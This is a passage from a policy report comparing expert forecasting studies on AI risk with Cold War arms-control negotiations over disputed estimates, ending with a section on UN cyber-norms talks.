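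Resolving some cruxes would widen disagreements. One was whether at least three of five named safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. A concerned participant called Riley gave a 30% chance of catastrophe, which would fall to 15% if the researchers did so and rise to 33.8% if they did not. The sceptic paired with Riley put the risk at practically zero either way and thought the researchers were very unlikely to revise their estimates that much. With the same weighting, the gap between the two would grow from 30 points to about 33.

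The table shows the median answers to several of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row do not combine exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the dangerous abilities | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five safety researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
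| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| War between major powers | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| An AI safety organisation that includes the US and China | 25% | 17% / 22.2% | 15% | 0.1% / 0.12% |

For each side, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would pay attention to superforecasters but ignore safety researchers. If governments behave similarly, Chinese and American officials will each look to experts from their own country, and an international report will have the most influence where it first persuades the experts a government already trusts.

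The two sides also had almost no other top cruxes in common. The concerned participants wanted to know about progress in making AI safe, while the sceptics wanted to know whether anyone had built technology capable of killing everyone. The answers to six questions, including whether American economic growth would average at least 4% and whether the United States would require tests before AI systems are deployed, would not have changed the median person's view on either side. In its summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that great cruxes are rare because, if a single question could settle a large disagreement, the people involved would probably already disagree less.

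### Agreement about 2030 and disagreement about 2100

The two studies suggest that agreement on forecasts for the next few years would not lead a body such as the UN Panel to agreement on the larger dispute. In the 2023 study, the median concerned participant gave a 65% chance to a milestone in AI coding by 2030, and the median sceptic gave 70%. The two groups also agreed about the long term. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned participants gave 88%.

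The concerned participants and the sceptics disagreed about what would happen next. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned participants reasoned from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. A better forecast of METR's time horizon would not have settled this disagreement.

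The two sides came much closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of terrible outcomes, including very low human well-being. The sceptics put the probability at 30% and the concerned participants at 40%, so they disagreed largely about when, and how completely, things would go wrong. One sceptic argued that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity calls for the same policy as a 25% chance, since both are far too high. Governments that reasoned this way could agree on precautions without first agreeing on a number.

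By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. An assessment body therefore could not settle the dispute about 2100 by giving more weight to members with better short-term records.

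### How the forecasts have fared

The same check showed that the tournament's participants had badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probabilities they assigned in 2022 to outcomes that later occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
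| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on AI, but across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, expecting cheaper clean hydrogen and far more capture of carbon dioxide from the air than the world achieved by 2024. Their errors on AI therefore did not come from a general habit of underrating new technology.

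The Millennium Prize forecast became outdated even sooner. In September 2026, about a year after the panel answered, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). A quarter of the experts had given such an event a 30% chance or less of happening by the deadline, which was still 14 years away.

The panel also underestimated METR's time horizon. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what length of task the best AI system would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. This implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR's long-run trend for its 50% horizon. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026)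 reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The experts' longer-range forecast was hard to reconcile with their forecast for 2026. They gave an even chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, but at the growth rate implied by the 2026 forecast, it would get there around September 2027. They may have expected growth to slow, or they may not have connected the two questions. An assessment body could catch such inconsistencies by showing members what each of their answers implies for the others.

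Some forecasters have made the opposite error. The *AI 2027* storyline predicted faster progress than occurred. Long-range forecasts also tend to move later as time passes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a pattern, found in limited data, in which forecasters put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. The 2023 survey's median was 24 years ahead. In spring 2026 the median expert on the institute's panel gave 2050, again 24 years ahead, though for a different definition of the milestone.

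The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. They gave that an 80% chance, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050. Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, think there is about an even chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The forecasts are two decades apart, though both groups are well informed and follow much the same public evidence.

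### Convergence without a debate

The panel's 2026 surveys do contain one sign of convergence. The institute asked members to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technologies, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. It compared the spring 2026 answers with those from nine months earlier.

| Mean expected impact | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
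| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 without any organised debate. The most likely cause is nine months of visible AI progress, which surprised the superforecasters more, but members may also have read the panel's earlier results and moved towards them. Three-quarters of the participants changed their answers by no more than one point, and the gap between experts and the public widened. Most of the experts on this panel are not the committed safety researchers of the 2023 study, so the result does not show that the older dispute has faded.

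Experts now think AI is much more dangerous if it progresses rapidly. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median expert put the chance at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical work. The pace of AI therefore looks like a better crux than it did in 2023, when most questions about capability changed few people's forecasts. This is probably because the 2026 question described a complete transformation, while the earlier ones concerned single abilities.

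The panel also forecasts benefits, which matter more to many developing countries. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* lists a ten-year rise in life expectancy among the gains that forecasters associate with rapid progress. An international body that published forecasts of both benefits and harms could address the concerns of governments that fear missing out on AI as well as those that fear AI itself. Both sets of forecasts depend on whether rapid progress arrives, so they share a source of error.

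### What errors do to a body that publishes forecasts

Even a perfectly calibrated body will often look wrong. If it publishes a hundred forecasts of 10%, about ten of the events should happen, and a government that dislikes the body could present each one as a failure. The tournament's record on AI was worse than this kind of bad luck would explain. If its four AI questions had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of the combined outcome. But one mistaken belief about the pace of AI could produce all four errors, so the questions were not independent. If the members of an international body share such a belief, all of its AI forecasts can be wrong in the same direction.

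In the tournament, the median of many forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecast, which supports pooling the views of a large panel. But individual forecasters did not beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend, and even the pooled forecasts did not clearly beat it. The UN Panel could therefore publish the trend beside its members' forecast and explain any difference. It could also publish the spread of members' forecasts, since an average would have hidden the minority who expected the Olympiad result.

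Careless wording can do as much damage as a bad forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report on the expert panel after readers found that it had misdescribed the answers to one question, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Panellists had predicted how the panel would later judge the pace of AI, but the report presented their answers as ordinary probabilities. The institute corrected the text quickly, but a rival government could cite a similar error in a UN document as a reason to reject the whole assessment.

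Questions about what governments will do are particularly open to dispute. In spring 2026 the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count, because the models had already been released. The ruling followed the published criteria, but officials in a country that had just lost access might not accept it. Governments would need to agree in advance on who decides such cases.

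There is also no standard method for estimating AI risk. Engineers estimate the risk of a nuclear accident by breaking it into component failures and assigning each a probability. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explain that this works poorly for general-purpose AI because nobody can list in advance all the ways it might fail. They found no consensus on the best way to model AI risk, and note that it is hard to get well-calibrated expert estimates for existing risk models. A body that published a single figure for catastrophic risk would have to defend both the figure and the method used to produce it.

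### Who has not yet taken part

The participants in all these exchanges spoke for themselves. Few were officials, and none had instructions from a government or risked their career by changing their mind. The 277 experts in the panel's second survey were computer scientists, people from industry, economists and think-tank researchers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). The institute works in English, most participants in its studies come from English-speaking countries, and it weights its public sample to represent the United States.

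These differences could make agreement harder or easier for officials. They might be less free to move towards a rival's forecast, and more inclined to report one that serves their side. But they also have to make decisions together, whereas the people in the 2023 study could leave without agreeing on anything. The journal version of that study is *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). Those limits are a warning for diplomacy, but the participants faced a much more speculative question than most negotiators would.

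None of these studies was designed to have Americans and Chinese debate the same questions. A study designed to do this could recruit equal numbers from each country, including officials who answer anonymously, and write every question in both languages before forecasting begins. The organisers should choose questions that are central to the disagreement and will be resolved within a year or two, and should ask about the rival country's conduct as well as the technology. They could then compare the gap between the two national medians with the spread of forecasts within each team. If the spread were larger, nationality would explain less of the disagreement than the governments' public narratives suggest.

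## Arms control history: talks in which estimates of the threat were disputed

Unlike the students and forecasters in these studies, American and Soviet officials could refuse a treaty on behalf of their countries. During the Cold War they negotiated over atomic bombs, nuclear tests and armies in Europe while disagreeing about basic facts. Historians still argue about whether those disputes prevented agreement or gave governments a pretext for refusing deals they did not want. What happened once the facts became clear helps distinguish the two explanations. If a disputed estimate was the real obstacle, settling it should have brought a deal closer, whereas a government that had used the estimate as a pretext would have found another objection.

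### The first Soviet bomb and the Baruch Plan

In 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs, and American officials wanted to know how long that would last. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The forecasts in the table come from Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) and Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021).

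| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected arrival of the Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, government science advisers | September 1944 | Other countries could catch up within 4 years |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the American bomb project | September to November 1945 | 7–10 years at first, then 5–20, then 15–20 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps 6 years |
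| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| American intelligence analysts | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly not before 1970 |
| CIA | 24 August 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 |

President Harry Truman thought the Soviets would "never" manage it, according to Houghton's *(W)Archives* (2014).

Groves had access to more secrets than anyone else in the table but made one of the worst forecasts. He knew that his organisation controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, and he thought Soviet industry was too damaged to build a bomb quickly. Gordin explains that these problems did slow the Soviets down, but Groves had not allowed for Joseph Stalin's willingness to force a whole economy towards one goal. The CIA's analysts relied on pre-war geological surveys, which showed little Soviet uranium. In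 January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in East Germany reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of that purity had no plausible use except in refining uranium, and 30 tons a month was enough to produce 60 tons of uranium metal. The analysts decided that the Soviets could not have enough ore for this, and kept their forecast.

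Many American forecasters agreed on "five years", but some meant a first test and others meant a stockpile or a bomb that could reach the United States. Some who said five years in 1945 were still saying it in 1948. A UN panel whose members all gave the same date for "human-level AI" could have the same problem.

The dispute was almost entirely among Americans, and the two governments never negotiated over the forecast date. The forecasts mattered because they affected how much the United States thought it needed to concede. In March 1946 a State Department committee proposed that a UN authority should own all the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear activity. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States at the UN's Atomic Energy Commission, presented a tougher version in June. It began with a survey of Soviet uranium and left the surrender of American bombs until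 a late stage. It also removed the Security Council veto over punishing violators. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, starting with a ban and the destruction of all bombs within three months. His proposal also kept the veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe find that American officials made policy believing that a Soviet bomb was many years away, and that most worried too little about an arms race. This fits Fearon's account of bargaining, because an official who expected a twenty-year monopoly had less to lose from a failed negotiation than one who expected a four-year monopoly. Bush and Conant, who expected four years, warned of an arms race and wanted to share scientific information.

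A better American forecast would probably not have changed Stalin's mind. He had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, but this is poor evidence that he wanted a deal, because one of his scientific advisers had warned that the Soviet position looked weak without such a proposal. In December, ten members of the UN commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

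Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of Baruch's plan "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet military secrets. The veto was a weaker reason to refuse because, as critics pointed out at the time, other states could act against a treaty violator whatever the Security Council decided. Some historians go further and describe the plan as a propaganda ploy. Others are less sure that it had to fail. Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in late 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. According to a review in Times Higher Education, Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko seem reluctant to call the failure inevitable, though they show how large the obstacles were.

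The mistaken forecasts therefore probably made the American offer less generous, but they don't explain the Soviet refusal. The Soviet test in 1949 ended the forecasting dispute but didn't produce an agreement. The United States responded by developing the hydrogen bomb, which it tested in 1952.

### Geneva, 1958: the experts agree

The test ban talks are a better case for judging whether shared science helps, because scientists from both sides met to produce an agreed assessment. By the mid-1950s, radioactive fallout had made nuclear testing unpopular around the world. President Dwight Eisenhower wanted scientists to work out how to detect secret tests before the diplomats met. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a test ban was a political question, but then agreed. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) notes that Soviet officials saw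 the scientists' meeting as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans saw it as a way to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Its hardest problem was telling an underground explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards, so it should first move the ground up at every distant seismic station, while an earthquake should first move it down at some of them. The experts had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, a small American test called Rainier, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT).

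The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that the world would need about 650 posts to identify 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. The British suggested 160 to 170 posts, which they thought could identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more, and everyone accepted a similar system. The experts left open who would decide when inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious event.

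The experts had reached real agreement, and it had political effects. The day after the conference closed, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year and begin negotiations. All three nuclear powers stopped that autumn, after hurrying through a last series of tests.

### New data and old loyalties

Hardtack II, the last American series, included several underground explosions. In January 1959 the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that, on the new evidence, the Geneva system would work only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, not five. James Fisk, who had led the American experts, told officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. The Soviet government called the data an attempt to sabotage the talks and refused for months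 to discuss them. Some Americans were also suspicious, and a writer in The Harvard Crimson (1959) thought the way the government had released the information seemed deliberately misleading. The US Atomic Energy Commission had already damaged its credibility by announcing that no station more than 400 kilometres away had detected Rainier. It raised the figure to 3,700 after scientists protested.

Experts from both sides met again in November and December 1959. They had the same measurements but fitted different formulas for the seismic magnitude *M* of an explosion with a yield of *Y* kilotons:

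American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*

Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + (2/3) log *Y*

The two formulas differ by about 0.1 at 20 kilotons but by 0.55 at one kiloton. The larger gap mattered a great deal because small earthquakes are far more common than big ones. The American formula put the number of earthquakes at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion at about 25,000 a year, while the Soviet experts' final figure was 3,000.

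Much of the difference came from the choice of data. A layer deep in the Earth bends seismic waves away from stations between roughly 1,000 and 2,500 kilometres from an explosion, so these stations record weak signals. The Soviet scientists left out these stations, which the Americans included, and also left out the smaller explosions when fitting their formula. A formula that seismologists published in 1981 for the same Nevada test site gives a magnitude of 3.92 for a one-kiloton explosion, almost exactly halfway between the Soviet and American figures.

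The American delegation also presented a theory that a country could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a huge underground cavity. Because the explosion would not crush the surrounding rock, the seismic signal might be up to 300 times weaker. Soviet experts first suggested that a cavity might even strengthen the signal, then accepted the theory but doubted that anyone could use it. An American seismologist supported their doubt in the magazine Engineering and Science, estimating that a cavity for a five-kiloton explosion would take about two years to dig and cost $5 million to $20 million. Small chemical explosions confirmed that muffling works, though the cavities weakened the signal less than 300-fold.

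Barth found in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed about whether a test ban was a good idea. Hans Bethe supported a ban and Albert Latter opposed it, but both argued that muffling could work.

The scientists may have been arguing in good faith rather than following orders, because the data were uncertain enough for honest people on both sides to reach the conclusion that suited their government. The American political commentator Robert Gilpin accused the Soviet delegation in 1962 of specious arguments and contrived technicalities, and the Soviets accused the Americans of using one-sided material to undermine confidence in the system. Barth read the verbatim records and found that the Soviet scientists did all they could to save the 1958 conclusions, but nothing in the records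 shows that they disbelieved their own arguments. The American scientists' instructions did not tell them to emphasise disagreement. A scientific panel on AI could divide in the same way without anyone acting in bad faith.

Later evidence supported the Soviet experts' optimism about detection more than the American experts' caution. In 1959 the American seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number was about zero. They had learned to tell earthquakes from explosions by comparing surface waves with deep waves. When an earthquake and an explosion produce deep waves of the same strength, the earthquake's surface waves are several times larger.

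### Haggling over inspections

In February 1960 the United States proposed to avoid the argument about small explosions by banning underground tests only above seismic magnitude 4.75. The Soviet Union accepted this threshold in March, provided that all three countries also suspended smaller tests. American experts thought the threshold corresponded to about 20 kilotons. It later turned out to be about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, where the same explosion produces a stronger signal. The Soviet government had accepted a limit about four times stricter for itself than for the United States, probably without either side realising it. In May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and hopes of a quick agreement collapsed.

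The negotiators then argued over how many suspicious events inspectors could visit in the Soviet Union each year. The table combines figures from Richards and Zavales and from Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003).

| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| Early 1962 | 12–20 | None |
| Late 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
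| Early 1963 | Kennedy willing to consider 5 or 6 | 2–3 |

The United States reduced its demands partly because of new evidence. In 1962 seismologists lowered their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, and expected only 10 to 15 events a year to remain unidentified. This counts against the idea that the American government used seismology merely as an excuse.

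The remaining difference still had some practical importance. Suppose that 15 events a year looked suspicious, three of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test. Three inspections would have a 52% chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have an 88% chance. Seismologists could supply most of the numbers for this calculation, but politicians had to judge whether a 52% risk of exposure was enough to deter cheating.

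The Soviet refusal had little to do with the estimates. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". Better American data could not have removed that fear, though better remote detection would have made inspectors less necessary. The two sides may also have misunderstood each other. According to a second-hand account in an interview by the broadcaster WGBH, American scientists gave their Soviet contacts the impression that three inspections would be enough, while the American negotiator had written instructions to ask for seven.

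President John F. Kennedy also faced opposition at home. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to continue testing to keep America's lead in nuclear weapons, and the physicist Edward Teller warned Congress that the Soviets could cheat. Richards and Zavales judge that a comprehensive treaty would probably have failed in the Senate even if the two governments had agreed on a number. But people who opposed the ban for other reasons could use doubts about seismic detection to persuade undecided senators. Opponents can therefore block a treaty by citing an uncertain estimate, even as a pretext, because the people they persuade may have sincere doubts.

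The Soviet Union had meanwhile resumed testing in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed within weeks. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both governments were more willing to compromise. In July 1963 they and Britain gave up on banning underground tests and agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could detect violations for itself. The Limited Test Ban Treaty has no inspections or international monitoring system. Because it left out underground tests, the three governments did not have to agree on how many earthquakes could be mistaken for bomb tests.

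### Was seismology the obstacle?

By the late 1960s, detection had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963. If doubts about detection had been the only obstacle, the governments could have agreed on a comprehensive test ban soon afterwards, but they did not complete one until 1996. In the three decades after the early talks failed, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. This is strong evidence for the argument that the doubts about detection were a pretext.

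Richards and Zavales nevertheless think the perceived weakness of seismology "helped strongly" to prevent a full ban. They point out that the American, Soviet and British leaders of 1958 to 1963 all appeared to want one. Burr and Montford put more weight on disagreement over inspections and on military pressure to keep testing. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists technical uncertainty alongside domestic pressure and the wish to win over world opinion. These accounts are compatible. Pessimistic estimates did the most harm during a short period when leaders were interested in a deal, and that period ended before seismologists had corrected the estimates.

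### Measuring each other's bombs

In 1974 the two superpowers signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the argument moved from whether a test had happened to how large it was. Richards and Zavales give later formulas for the two main test sites:

Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*

Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

A legal 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of about 6.1 by the second formula. Anyone who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get about 470 kilotons and conclude that the Soviets had broken the treaty. American analysts corrected for the difference between the sites but disagreed about the size of the correction. From 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, while many seismologists outside the government thought the evidence was consistent with compliance.

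The two governments settled the matter by measuring each other's explosions. In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada in August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet test in Kazakhstan in September. They placed cables in the ground near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed each cable from one end, and the scientists calculated the yield from how fast it shortened. Seismic stations recorded the same explosions, so both sides could check their seismic formulas against known yields. In 1990 they agreed on rules for direct measurement and brought the 1974 treaty into force.

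In this case, resolving the technical dispute did lead to agreement, but resolving it required a political change first. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet government admitted foreign scientists to places that Khrushchev would have closed to them. It had already let a private American group set up seismometers near the Kazakh test site in 1986.

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, with members from Western, Eastern and neutral countries, to design a system for exchanging seismic data. Its mandate did not include judging whether the system would be good enough to verify a test ban, so the group could keep working through years when governments were not seriously negotiating. It ran large international trials in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995. The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 drew on this work for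 the treaty's monitoring system, which has 170 seismic stations.

The monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty could detect much weaker signals than experts had expected from the system they proposed in 1958. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, even though experts had agreed on the monitoring system and governments had signed a text that included it.

### Counting soldiers in central Europe

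NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact opened talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions in Vienna in October 1973. The negotiators planned to cut troop numbers in central Europe, so they needed to know how many troops were there. In December 1976 a NATO spokesman put NATO's ground forces at about 770,000 and said the Warsaw Pact had over 150,000 more, according to The Press' *Vienna talks on troop levels adjourned* (1976). That summer the Warsaw Pact had put its own total at about 805,000, only slightly above NATO's.

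The difference determined how many troops each side would have to cut. If both alliances were to end up with equal forces, the Eastern figures implied cuts of similar size. By Western figures, NATO would remove 90,000 to 100,000 troops and the Warsaw Pact about 240,000, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Setting Limits on Conventional Arms*. Accepting NATO's estimate would therefore have committed the East to much larger cuts.

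Both sides' figures were open to question. In a joint memorandum (CIA, 1974), American intelligence agencies raised the estimate of Soviet tanks in the area from 8,600 to 9,100 and promised to update it every quarter. Estimates also depended on definitions. In 1988 a London research institute put NATO's troops at 2.34 million and the Warsaw Pact's at 2.14 million, but in its own report that November, NATO claimed that the East had the advantage. NATO said differences in counting rules could produce such discrepancies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority*.

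The dispute over troop numbers was probably partly a pretext. Bluth, using archives opened after the Cold War, describes an Eastern side that sought to preserve its advantages while limiting West Germany's forces. The Heritage Foundation argues that Western governments entered the talks mainly to stop their own defences from unravelling, which long negotiations could do without producing a treaty. The talks still failed after NATO stopped insisting, in December 1985, on agreed troop figures before the first withdrawals. NATO asked for 30 inspections a year instead, but the East rejected the offer, and the talks ended in February 1989 without a treaty.

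American officials saw the data as a real obstacle. At the end of January 1989, the Warsaw Pact published detailed figures for its forces for the first time. The figures still differed from NATO's, but one American official called them "in the right ballpark", and others hoped they would ease new talks on conventional forces due to open in March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*.

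The timing suggests that political change produced the better data, rather than the reverse. In December 1988 Gorbachev had announced large unilateral cuts in troops and tanks. A Soviet government willing to make unequal cuts had much less reason to hide the imbalance. The Warsaw Pact now accepted that it had many more tanks, though it argued that NATO's anti-tank weapons and aircraft offset this advantage.

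The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and Warsaw Pact members signed in November 1990, limited five kinds of equipment but not troops. Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals. The parties exchanged detailed lists, and inspectors could visit bases and watch the destruction of surplus weapons. Tanks are easier to count than soldiers, because counting soldiers requires deciding whether those who build roads are part of the fighting force. A fixed ceiling also made past estimates less important, since each side had to reach the same number wherever it had started. Some suspicion remained because the Soviet Union, before signing, had moved thousands of tanks east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply.

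### What outsiders can see of an AI system

Cold War governments could check many facts about a rival without its permission, because seismic waves cross borders and satellites can photograph tanks. Testers can learn an AI model's capabilities only by running it on suitable tasks, and the result depends on how well they get it to perform. A government or company can keep its best model away from outside testers. Even with access, testers may lack suitable tasks, as METR found for time horizons above 16 hours. Zaidi and Dafoe list verification among the reasons nuclear weapons are a poor analogy for AI. They add that companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled early nuclear technology, and that AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops bringing a strategic advantage.

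Data centres are the closest equivalent to tanks, because they are large and use a great deal of electricity. But inferring a model's capability from computing power is difficult in the same way as inferring a bomb's yield from a seismic signal. Two laboratories with equal computing power can produce models of different quality, just as equal explosions in Nevada and Kazakhstan produced different seismic magnitudes. The UN Panel's figures for American and Chinese computing power are therefore not enough to determine how far apart the two countries' models are in capability.

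Analysts in the 1940s knew that the Soviet Union was short of uranium and that Western export controls made some equipment hard to obtain. They were right that shortages slowed the Soviet programme, but wrong about how long it would take. An American forecast of Chinese AI that relies heavily on a shortage of advanced chips could go wrong in the same way, especially if analysts dismiss evidence of progress because they assume the shortage rules it out.

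American and Chinese testers could try an AI version of the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side would test a model supplied by the other and they would compare results. This would show whether their tests agree, and might prevent a dispute like the one over which seismic stations to count. It would reveal much less about models that neither side had offered for testing. The comparison could also be out of date within months, whereas the correction for Kazakh rock remained valid from one explosion to the next.

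Governments could still copy the Group of Scientific Experts by asking scientists from rival countries to develop and test measurements before anyone negotiates limits. The seismologists could practise on earthquakes, which happen every day and are not secret. AI testers could start with public models but would eventually need access to unreleased ones, which companies own and the American government now assesses in secret.

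## Talks on cyber operations and autonomous weapons

In the more recent talks on cyber operations and on autonomous weapons, governments have disagreed about what to count. American and Soviet negotiators argued for years about how many tanks the other side had, but they meant much the same thing by "tank". A better forecast cannot settle a dispute about what to count, because forecasters need to know what counts as the event before they can give it a probability.

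### Two meanings of security

Russia raised the security of information technology at the UN General Assembly in 1998. Western governments usually speak of cybersecurity, meaning the protection of computers, networks and data from break-ins and sabotage, while Russia and China speak of "information security", which also covers what people read and watch. In 2009 the members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, including Russia and China, signed an agreement whose list of threats included spreading information harmful to other states' political systems and moral and cultural life. Two years later Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a UN code of conduct under which states would cooperate to curb such information. Western governments thought the code would give censorship international approval.

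A computer worm that shuts down a power station is a threat under both the American and Russian concepts, but a foreign website that encourages people to protest against their government is a threat only under the Russian one. Suppose American and Russian analysts agree that next year will bring 40 serious break-ins and 200 foreign propaganda campaigns. Asked how many threats to expect, the Americans would answer 40 and the Russians 240. More evidence would not reconcile their answers, because the analysts already agree about what will happen.

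### How the cyber experts agreed, failed and agreed again

The UN General Assembly gave the subject of cyber operations to a series of small expert groups that worked by consensus. Most of the experts were officials who spoke for their governments, so when a group agreed on a report, those governments had accepted it too. In 2013 a group of 15, including experts from the United States, Russia and China, agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to what states do with information technology. In 2015 a group of 20 added 11 voluntary norms, including one that a state should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure.

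Neither group decided whether hostile content is a threat to security. They could agree on norms because the norms were not binding and covered conduct that every government said it opposed. In December 2015, five months after the second group finished, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

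The next group, of 25 experts, failed in June 2017 when it tried to say how the law applies. Western experts wanted the report to confirm three points:

- A state may defend itself by force if a cyber operation amounts to an "armed attack", the term used in the UN Charter.
- A state may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps short of force, against a state that has broken the law first.
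- International humanitarian law, which limits how armies may fight, covers cyber operations in war.

Cuba's expert publicly rejected this, arguing that it would turn cyberspace into a battlefield and let a state answer an alleged hack with military force. Russia and China reportedly objected too. The American expert, Michele Markoff, said that governments unwilling to affirm these rules seemed to believe they could act online without limits.

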